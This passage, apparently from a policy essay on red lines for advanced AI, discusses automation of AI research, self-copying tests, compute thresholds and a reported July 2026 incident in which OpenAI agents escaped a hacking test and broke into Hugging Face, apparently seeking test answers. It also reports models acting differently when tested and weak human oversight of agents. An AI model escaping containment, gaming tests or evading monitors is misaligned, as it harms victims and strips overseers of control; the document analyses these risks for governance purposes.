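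Recursive self-improvement can also happen without a program rewriting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the loop can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people and computers, so a definition has to specify how much of the work people do, and at which points in the loop. A law against programs that edit their own code would not cover a company that used each model to design the next one.

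### Four stages of automation

The first stage is AI writing code. This is hard to condemn, because programmers have used software to produce other software for decades. A company can also have AI write more of its code each month without anyone noticing a sudden change.

In the second stage, people set a goal and AI runs experiments to reach it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these results as speed-ups of real training, but they do show a model far outperforming people at a narrow research task.

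The third stage is choosing the research, and the evidence there is mixed. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. On Anthropic's measure, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best available result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

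Anthropic also asked Claude what to do next at 129 moments when one of its researchers was about to make a bad choice. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time. In another 127 cases where the researcher had already made a good choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Zvi reports that scores on an Anthropic test of taste in safety research have been falling over time with a shortcut removed, though he concedes that the answers may be matters of opinion.

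In the fourth stage, AI designs and builds its successor with no human involved. Only this stage has a natural threshold, the point where human involvement reaches zero. A company can hand over the choice of research gradually, starting with small decisions such as the next command and working up to the next year's programme. That handover has no similar threshold, although it looks like a change of kind because whoever picks the goals directs the work.

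Even removing the last person from the research may change very little. If she approved everything put in front of her, the work would go on as before. Removing her would be a serious loss of control only if she understood the work and could stop it.

### What the companies report

Companies have published several measures of how far this has gone. All the figures below are their own, and no outside body has confirmed them.

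| Measure | What it counts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code | Share of the lines added to its production code that it can attribute to Claude | More than 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Share of its AI research and development in which Claude "leads", doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises | 26% in August 2026, from under 1% in February |
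| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Whether a system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | Reached, OpenAI said in September 2026 |

The share of code that AI writes depends on what one counts. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code. With or without these, the share could reach 100% while people still made every important decision.

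The index gets closer to those decisions. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with "little or no human involvement". At level 4, "leads", a person still supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI called its own ratings on this scale "quite subjective". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic found no area of its research at level 5, but more than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

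To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the finest level. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. The rise from 1% to 26% is probably too large to be an artefact of the grading. But a government couldn't base a prohibition on a score assigned by the company's own product.

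OpenAI's intern still needs a lot of supervision. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, which puts the intern in the second stage.

Another Anthropic test is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. It is based on the effect of automation rather than on who does the work, which is closer to what people fear but hard to measure. The think tank IFP found that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested faster growth since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Even a real doubling might come from extra chips rather than automation.

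Company judgements about automation can also rest on thin evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model.

A sustained doubling also gives late warning. If observers need a year to be sure that the pace has doubled, developers will have made two years' worth of progress at the old pace by the time anyone objects.

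### When a feedback loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when the process Good described, of machines designing better machines, would lead to "self-sustaining acceleration". This means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same.

Their basic model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms affect how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Progress accelerates if

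*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

Here, a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the output of new improvements by *a*%. It also raises AI's capabilities by *b*%, and each 1% increase in capabilities raises the output of new improvements by *c*%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so algorithms keep getting better but by a smaller percentage each year. If AI became more useful to researchers and *c* rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and the percentage would grow each year. The percentage might not keep growing, because a shortage of data, chips or human judgement could push the total back below 1.

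Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the loop's strength from real data, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of their own gains, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough, but that it has been getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

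This threshold is less arbitrary than most numbers proposed for AI, since progress behaves differently on either side of it. But it would not work as a public line, because nobody can observe the total directly, and the estimate depends on how much engineers think AI helps them, which METR has found they can overestimate.

In the model, full automation of research and accelerating progress can also occur separately, though the phrase "recursive self-improvement" tends to conflate them. A company could automate all its research and still see progress slow down, because the remaining ideas were harder to find or it had run short of chips. Progress could also keep accelerating while people were still doing part of the research, because the condition only requires that their number stay the same. A ban on research without humans would therefore not necessarily prevent runaway acceleration, but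 it might still keep a person involved who could notice it and stop it.

### What AI researchers think of a red line

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

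Participants disagreed about whether to set a red line, which Field and colleagues defined as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. Almost all participants favoured more transparency. One researcher at a leading company thought that any threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" later, because AI might pass it without much happening. Another researcher at a leading company expected verification to be "a nightmare".

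The most important objection for a taboo came from a forecaster at a nonprofit, who said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. The companies' measures support this objection. A rule that "AI must not set off a runaway process" describes the fear well, but nobody can tell when a developer has broken it. A rule that "Claude must not write more than 90% of merged code" is much easier to check, but a company could break it just by having Claude write a large batch of tedious bug fixes.

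The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to be interviewed may have had stronger views than those who didn't. The interviews also predate most of the rise in Anthropic's figures, so some participants might answer differently now. But the forecaster's point doesn't depend on how many people share it.

Some people who accept the danger would use thresholds without a ban. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP proposes pacing development by identifying which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, then encouraging companies that pass a threshold to move people and chips into safety work or useful applications.

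### A human who always says yes

The most promising line here is "no human in the loop", meaning that AI may not build its successor without human involvement. It is easy to state, and like "no gas" it sets the limit at zero. A company would know in advance that it was about to cross the line, because it would have to decide to remove the people. The rule also wouldn't need updating every year. Some participants in the interview study considered a version from a Beijing statement, under which no AI should improve itself "without explicit human approval".

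A company could comply by keeping one person to approve whatever the AI produced. Levels 4 and 5 on Epoch AI's scale differ largely in what the human does, so a nominal approver could keep a project at level 4 while the AI did exactly what it would have done alone.

Real supervision is already hard to provide. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, and that the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Spending one second on each would take a person over 31 years without a break. Anthropic uses automated monitors instead. One checks every action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human.

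This may be a sensible way to watch so many agents, but then "human in the loop" can't mean a person approving each step. The rule would have to specify which decisions a person must make, such as whether to start training a new model, and observers could disagree about whether those were the ones that mattered.

Competition will push companies to reduce the role of humans. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes. A professor in the interview study expected that people would become the bottleneck in research as a whole and that companies would try to remove them "by all means".

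An inspector would find it hard to tell real supervision from a formality. The records might list a name beside every decision without showing whether that person understood it or could have refused. The inspector could ask how often the approver refused, but a company that expected the question could arrange occasional refusals. A better test would be to have the approver explain why the new model should work and what might go wrong. That would catch many nominal approvers, but experts would have to assess the answers, so whether a company had crossed the line would become a matter of judgment.

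Outsiders may not know that there is anything to inspect. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Employees would be the most likely to notice, and the July letter suggests that many of them are worried. A strong norm among researchers might lead some to refuse such work or report it, which would help even if inspectors could prove nothing.

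An insider can easily condemn self-improvement without giving anything up, as Wang did in his essay of November 2026. Common Dreams reports that he warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human ability, and that people may lose control of unconstrained self-improvement. He wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with much of this but pointed out that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should force it to.

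"Handover" is a good word for a taboo because people can object to a handover without knowing how a model is trained. "Unconstrained" is less useful because every company can point to some constraint on its research, even if it is only a person who approves the work as a formality.

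## Can self-copying or escape from control be the line?

Outsiders can rarely see who is directing research inside an AI company. They are more likely to notice when an AI system copies itself onto somebody else's computer, keeps running after its operators try to stop it, or breaks into another company. Several groups have therefore proposed red lines for what AI systems do, however clever they are.

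### Red lines for behaviour

Chinese and Western scientists drew up an early list of red lines for AI in March 2024, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The first line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help. Copying includes building a new system of similar or greater ability, so the line also covers much of recursive self-improvement. The other lines concern power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, damaging cyberattacks, and misleading designers or regulators about any of these. The scientists took the list to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

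The computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other experts developed the idea in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. They separate misuse by people from behaviour that is unacceptable even when it serves a reasonable request, such as spying on somebody through a webcam in order to help a user. Ideally, they argue, a red line should have three properties:

- Clarity: people can define and measure the forbidden behaviour.
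- Obvious unacceptability: crossing the line does severe harm and plainly offends against social norms.
- Universality: the line applies in the same way across contexts, countries and times.

They admit that some of their examples fall short. Whether advice on weapons is dangerous depends on who is asking, and the law on discrimination varies from country to country. They don't list self-copying or breaking into computers among the doubtful cases. But a line could have all three properties and people still couldn't tell where it was until somebody had crossed it.

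The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organisers don't endorse a particular line, but their examples include bans on systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation and on systems that people can't switch off immediately if they lose control.

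### Ability, inclination and event

A rule on self-copying could cover a system's ability to copy itself, its inclination to try when nobody has asked it to, or the act itself. IDAIS's rule concerns ability, because it covers what a system "should be able to" do. The World Economic Forum's version concerns the act, so a system that never copies itself complies, whatever it could do. Neither rule covers inclination.

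| Possible line | Who can observe it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The system is able to copy itself or break out | The developer, and testers with access to the model | After training, usually before release |
| It is inclined to do so unprompted | The developer, if its tests happen to bring the inclination out | Possibly not until the system acts |
| It has done so | The developer or the victim, and the public once one of them speaks up | Afterwards |

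Drawing the line at the ability to self-copy or escape gives the earliest warning, but it condemns systems that may never do either. If the line is instead drawn at the act itself, only systems that have done it are condemned, which is too late if the first serious escape is irreversible. Inclination is closest to what people fear but the hardest to establish, because a system that behaves well in a thousand tests may behave differently in a situation nobody tried. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions a few cases where models detected that they were being tested and acted differently.

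### Tests of self-copying

The institute, a government body, has tested models' ability to copy themselves by splitting the process into 20 smaller tasks across four stages: obtaining a model's files, obtaining computers to run them on, setting up the copy, and keeping it running. One task is to buy computing power from a cloud company. Evaluators normally ran each task ten times per model. On the 11 tasks for which the institute published a trend, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%.

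The tasks are simplified, and a real system would have to get through every stage in order without anyone noticing, so a score of 60% doesn't mean a 60% chance of escape. A model with one attempt and a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The models were also weakest at the last two stages. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to copy itself spontaneously. But those results are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

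Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai had already made a more dramatic claim in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They gave two freely available models control of a computer, told each to replicate itself there, and left it to work alone. Meta's model produced a separate, working copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's did so in nine of ten. Neither model ever refused. In one failed trial, the system shut down the program it was running on.

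Critics replied that the models had done little more than copy a working installation on the same machine. Nobody was trying to stop them, and they didn't have to find money or computers. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without any intelligence, so self-copying alone can't be what makes an AI system dangerous. The researchers had also ordered the copying, and even a system that copied itself to survive being shut down was following an instruction they had arranged for it to receive.

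The university's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves. It also described cases in which a system copied itself elsewhere without being explicitly told to. Those cases would be evidence that systems are inclined to copy themselves, but the UK institute, writing later, did not accept that anyone had yet shown such an inclination.

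By December 2024, nine months after the Beijing meeting, models that anybody could download would already have broken a strict ban on any ability to self-copy. The wording is also open to argument, since the Fudan researchers had approved the copying but hadn't helped with it. A ban might instead cover only systems that could copy themselves while skilled people tried to prevent it. Somebody would then have to decide how skilled those people must be, so the line would again be a point on a scale. It would also be hard to hold for long. The institute estimated that freely available models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so an ability that appeared at one company would soon be widely available.

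### The breach at Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face showed how a line drawn at escape works in practice. OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test run with reduced safeguards and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

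Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, said that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, he thought all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. If so, the ability, the inclination and the loss of control itself arrived at once. But the agents seem to have been inclined to cheat in an exam, which is different from having freedom as a goal.

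Whether the agents crossed a red line depends on whose wording one uses. The World Economic Forum's example forbids any unauthorised break-in by an AI system, and this was plainly one. IDAIS's rule covers only cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm, and Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. The Global Call's example concerns the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and an attack on a website for sharing AI models doesn't show whether these agents could do that. The press accounts describe an escape and a break-in but no self-copying.

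Still, people could recognise what had happened without consulting any of these texts. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reported that OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI, its victim and the investigating officials all agreed that a break-in had taken place, while there is much less agreement about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

### Condemnation and penalties

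American officials from both parties condemned OpenAI. Fifteen states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026), a Republican, subpoenaed the company and accused it of a "complete lack of oversight". Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

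Agreement about the breach did not lead to agreement about AI. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The following week President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" (Business Standard, *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*). The organisers of the Global Call had a vivid example of the behaviour they wanted to prohibit, yet the main demand in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which they co-wrote that month, was to limit recursive self-improvement.

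Penalties have come more slowly than criticism. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The state wants a court order to change the company's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled yet, but if one counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. It might count many more violations, and the order could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties.

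OpenAI has since restricted access to the main model involved, isolated its tests more thoroughly, limited their internet access and increased monitoring. California alleges that another agent still escaped during a training run on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. The state says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. The Global Call's example would forbid a system that people *cannot* switch off immediately, but it's not clear that it would cover one that they could have switched off immediately but didn't.

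### Accidents and shared blame

The nuclear taboo governs the decision to use nuclear weapons, but nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasised this when it called the breach a "warning shot" and referred to dangerous actions "that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). People tend to forgive accidents, and they can't shame software.

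California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack to human decisions and treats talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

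This argument makes the company look worse but the technology look more ordinary. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Bonta compares AI to a car or a toy, which nobody should test without safeguards if it can hurt people, but there is no taboo against cars or toys. If the fault lay in a badly built test, a company can build a better test and keep developing the same agents, which is not the lesson opponents of superintelligence want people to draw.

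OpenAI's other defence, which a spokesman gave to NPR, is that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Such admissions could disgrace the whole industry, but they could also make break-ins seem like a normal part of AI research. A customer who wants to punish OpenAI by leaving may find that the next company's systems have broken in somewhere too.

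Officials, at least, have not accepted this as an excuse. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. California has a strong financial reason to be lenient. AI-related companies there attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, by an August count, and half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times reports that this investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The state sued OpenAI anyway, which is some evidence that a visible event can provoke condemnation even from those who profit from the offender.

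But OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public by the time of the lawsuit, about a third of them at most. Not all of the rest were successful attacks, and some may have been trivial. A stronger stigma could reduce disclosure further, because a company that expects disgrace has more reason to keep quiet. Hugging Face could expose the July breach because it noticed the intruders, and a less skilled victim might not have.

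People could condemn a company for running a dangerous agent without both reliable containment and human monitoring, just as they condemn drunk driving even when nobody crashes. This line would apply before anything went wrong, and it would depend on a choice the company knowingly made. But it would be much less clear than a break-in, because testers sometimes have to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and only an expert could say whether the containment was good enough.

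## Can an amount of computing power be the line?

Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, is a single figure that a developer can work out before training starts. Measuring it doesn't require judging the developer's precautions. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that would ban training above a fixed number of operations. They would rather limit what models can do, but they chose compute as "an available proxy" because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

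Aguirre gives three reasons for limiting compute. More compute has reliably produced more capable general-purpose models. Auditors can count it with little ambiguity once they have good rules. Compute also requires specialised chips, which are expensive and extremely hard to make.

Those chips leave physical traces. Scher and colleagues measure computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that draws about 700 watts. A site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Aluminium smelters need similar amounts of power, so inspectors might have to visit them too, in case somebody has secretly turned one into a data centre.

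### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that the model reads. For each token, the computers do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

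6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

An inspector can check this figure against the hardware. If 20,000 H100s ran at 40% of their top speed, they would do about 8 × 10^18 operations a second and finish in about two and a half weeks. A developer that reported a much smaller run would have to explain what the chips did for the rest of the time.

The rule is approximate. Many models use a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts. A limit also gives developers a reason to stop just below it. If the model in the example were trained on 8 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, under 10^25, and its users might not notice the difference.

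### What the thresholds trigger

Several laws and proposals already contain a compute threshold, but they attach very different consequences to it.

| Law or proposal | Operations | What happens above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | In force |
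| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| S. 2938 | 10^26 | The federal government tests the model | Bill |
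| S. 5493 | 10^25 | Development pauses until a new department has written safety rules | Bill |
| Aguirre | Left blank, with GPT-4's roughly 10^25 as a reference point | Ban, with registration starting at a hundredth of the limit | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban, with approval and monitoring starting at 10^22 | Draft agreement |

None of the laws bans a model because of the amount of compute used to train it. The two American bills would go further. S. 2938, from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers to submit their most powerful models for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* says the bill treats publishing an open-source model as deploying it, so a developer couldn't avoid the tests by giving the model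 away.

S. 5493, the bill from Sanders and Casar, applies the figure of 10^25 only to its pause on advanced AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes that pause as temporary and the ban on superintelligence as permanent.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25, and there are certainly more now. At about the same time, Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models were above 10^24. A ban at either figure would therefore prohibit training models of a kind people already use.

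### The same ability for less

A fixed threshold gets weaker each year because developers find ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. Estimates of how fast this happens differ enormously.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Years until work that needed 10^25 operations needs 10^24 | Years until work that needed 10^24 operations needs 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
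| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The last column shows how long it would take for a run that Scher and colleagues would ban to shrink enough to need no approval.

They take the figure of 3 from 2024 work by Anson Ho and others, which found that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. The 95% interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or an improvement of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Aguirre cites a similar figure of 2.5 for image recognition. Ho and others at Epoch AI later estimated about 6 by comparing models across many benchmarks, again with wide margins.

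The figure of 60 comes from a rougher analysis that Aaron Scher, who helped write the draft agreement, posted online in December 2025. The analysis measures how little computing power a developer needs to match an ability that another model already has. Matching an ability is easier than reaching it first, partly because the developer can train a new model on the older model's answers. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast the most advanced models are improving, but it matters a good deal for a ban because the older models would still be available to learn from.

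Progress can also come in jumps. Ho's group estimated that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Officials who planned to lower a limit gradually might get no warning of another such jump.

Cheaper chips cause a separate problem because they let more people afford a given number of operations, even though they don't change what those operations can produce. Aguirre calculated that a top gaming card of the time would need about a thousand years to perform 10^25 operations. He expected a card of the same class to be about 30 times as fast within a decade or so.

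### Compute that the count misses

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about five months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was the better model, but Epoch AI estimated that it had taken less compute to train. OpenAI hasn't published either figure. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had gained more from extra training at the end of the process, where a model practises tasks such as solving problems, than from making the model bigger. The episode shows that a compute threshold placed between two models can catch the weaker one. It doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering, since Epoch AI expected OpenAI's later models to use more of it again.

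A developer can also use compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles at higher reasoning effort, with the same training compute.

Aguirre anticipated part of this problem and proposed a second cap, on how fast anyone may run a model. He estimated that 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second would match how fast people process text. The cap would stop one model from running far faster than its supervisors can think, but a company could still run thousands of slower copies. He concedes that enough networks, properly connected, might together form the kind of system he wants to prevent.

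Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability at a small fraction of the cost. Aguirre would count the teacher's training towards the student's total. That closes the loophole in principle, but a developer who collects text from the internet may not know which models wrote it. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 instead covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

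### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept all this. They reply that the count is only a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. European law uses it this way. A developer above 10^25 may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model that poses such a risk despite falling below the threshold. Mistakes are tolerable here because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some paperwork and run a few tests.

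They also point out that officials can lower a threshold. The European Commission can amend its own. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could write a new definition, which Congress would have to approve, according to Congress Docket. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could prove that their systems were safe.

But the limit would have to fall quickly. If efficiency triples every year, a limit of 10^25 has to drop to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 3.7 × 10^23 after three to stay equally strict. Successive cuts would restrict smaller companies, then universities, and eventually individuals. Scher and colleagues think that ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they propose stopping the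 efficiency improvements.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft starts with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council, and is meant to include every country. It divides training by size.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Only with approval, and under monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model that already exists | Banned |

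The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars, medicine and other uses that it considered safe.

Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what amount of training would be dangerous, so they chose a cautious limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations and would have been illegal under that limit. As a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Published models are harder to eliminate than warships because anybody may have downloaded a copy. The proposed agreement therefore leaves existing models in use and limits how much anyone can improve them.

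To train a model in the middle range, a developer would have to show the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and could allow only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Both governments would see the same records, which would remove the guesswork that made the agreement fail in the example with a line at 100.

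### Sixteen chips

Inspectors can check training only if they know where the chips are. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let people keep chips outside declared facilities if their combined power was no more than that of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger collection would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely.

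Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban starts. Somebody could therefore enter the monitored range unnoticed, but secretly reaching the banned range would be slow. The limit is also about as low as inspectors could hope to enforce. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100.

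In the declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the work to check whether the operator had described it honestly. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but not train large models. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

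The agreement would also track new chips from the factory onward. This is more feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine essential to producing them.

### Stopping the research

More efficient training would weaken the limit of 16 chips as well as the limit on operations. If efficiency tripled every year, the chip limit would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, even a single chip would be too many. So the agreement bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, as well as work on better AI chips and on spreading training across many small sites. It also bans funding, teaching and publishing prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue as long as it didn't advance general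 ability.

Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Governments might be able to watch them all, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Scher and colleagues also concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop an entirely different approach without attracting attention.

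The rule about research is the weakest part of the design. The compute limit stays meaningful only if the research stops, but the rule doesn't draw a clear line. It covers improvements that would "significantly" increase ability or "dramatically" reduce the compute required. Somebody would have to judge whether a mathematician's new method was significant enough, possibly before she had tried it on a large model. Officials could disagree about whether she had broken the agreement even if they counted operations precisely.

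The draft is also out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote it when existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to AI research, so they concentrated on training and mostly didn't restrict the use of finished models. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use too, which would be more intrusive. Anthropic now says that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. If that is roughly right, an agreement signed today would need the controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

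### Adoption in stages

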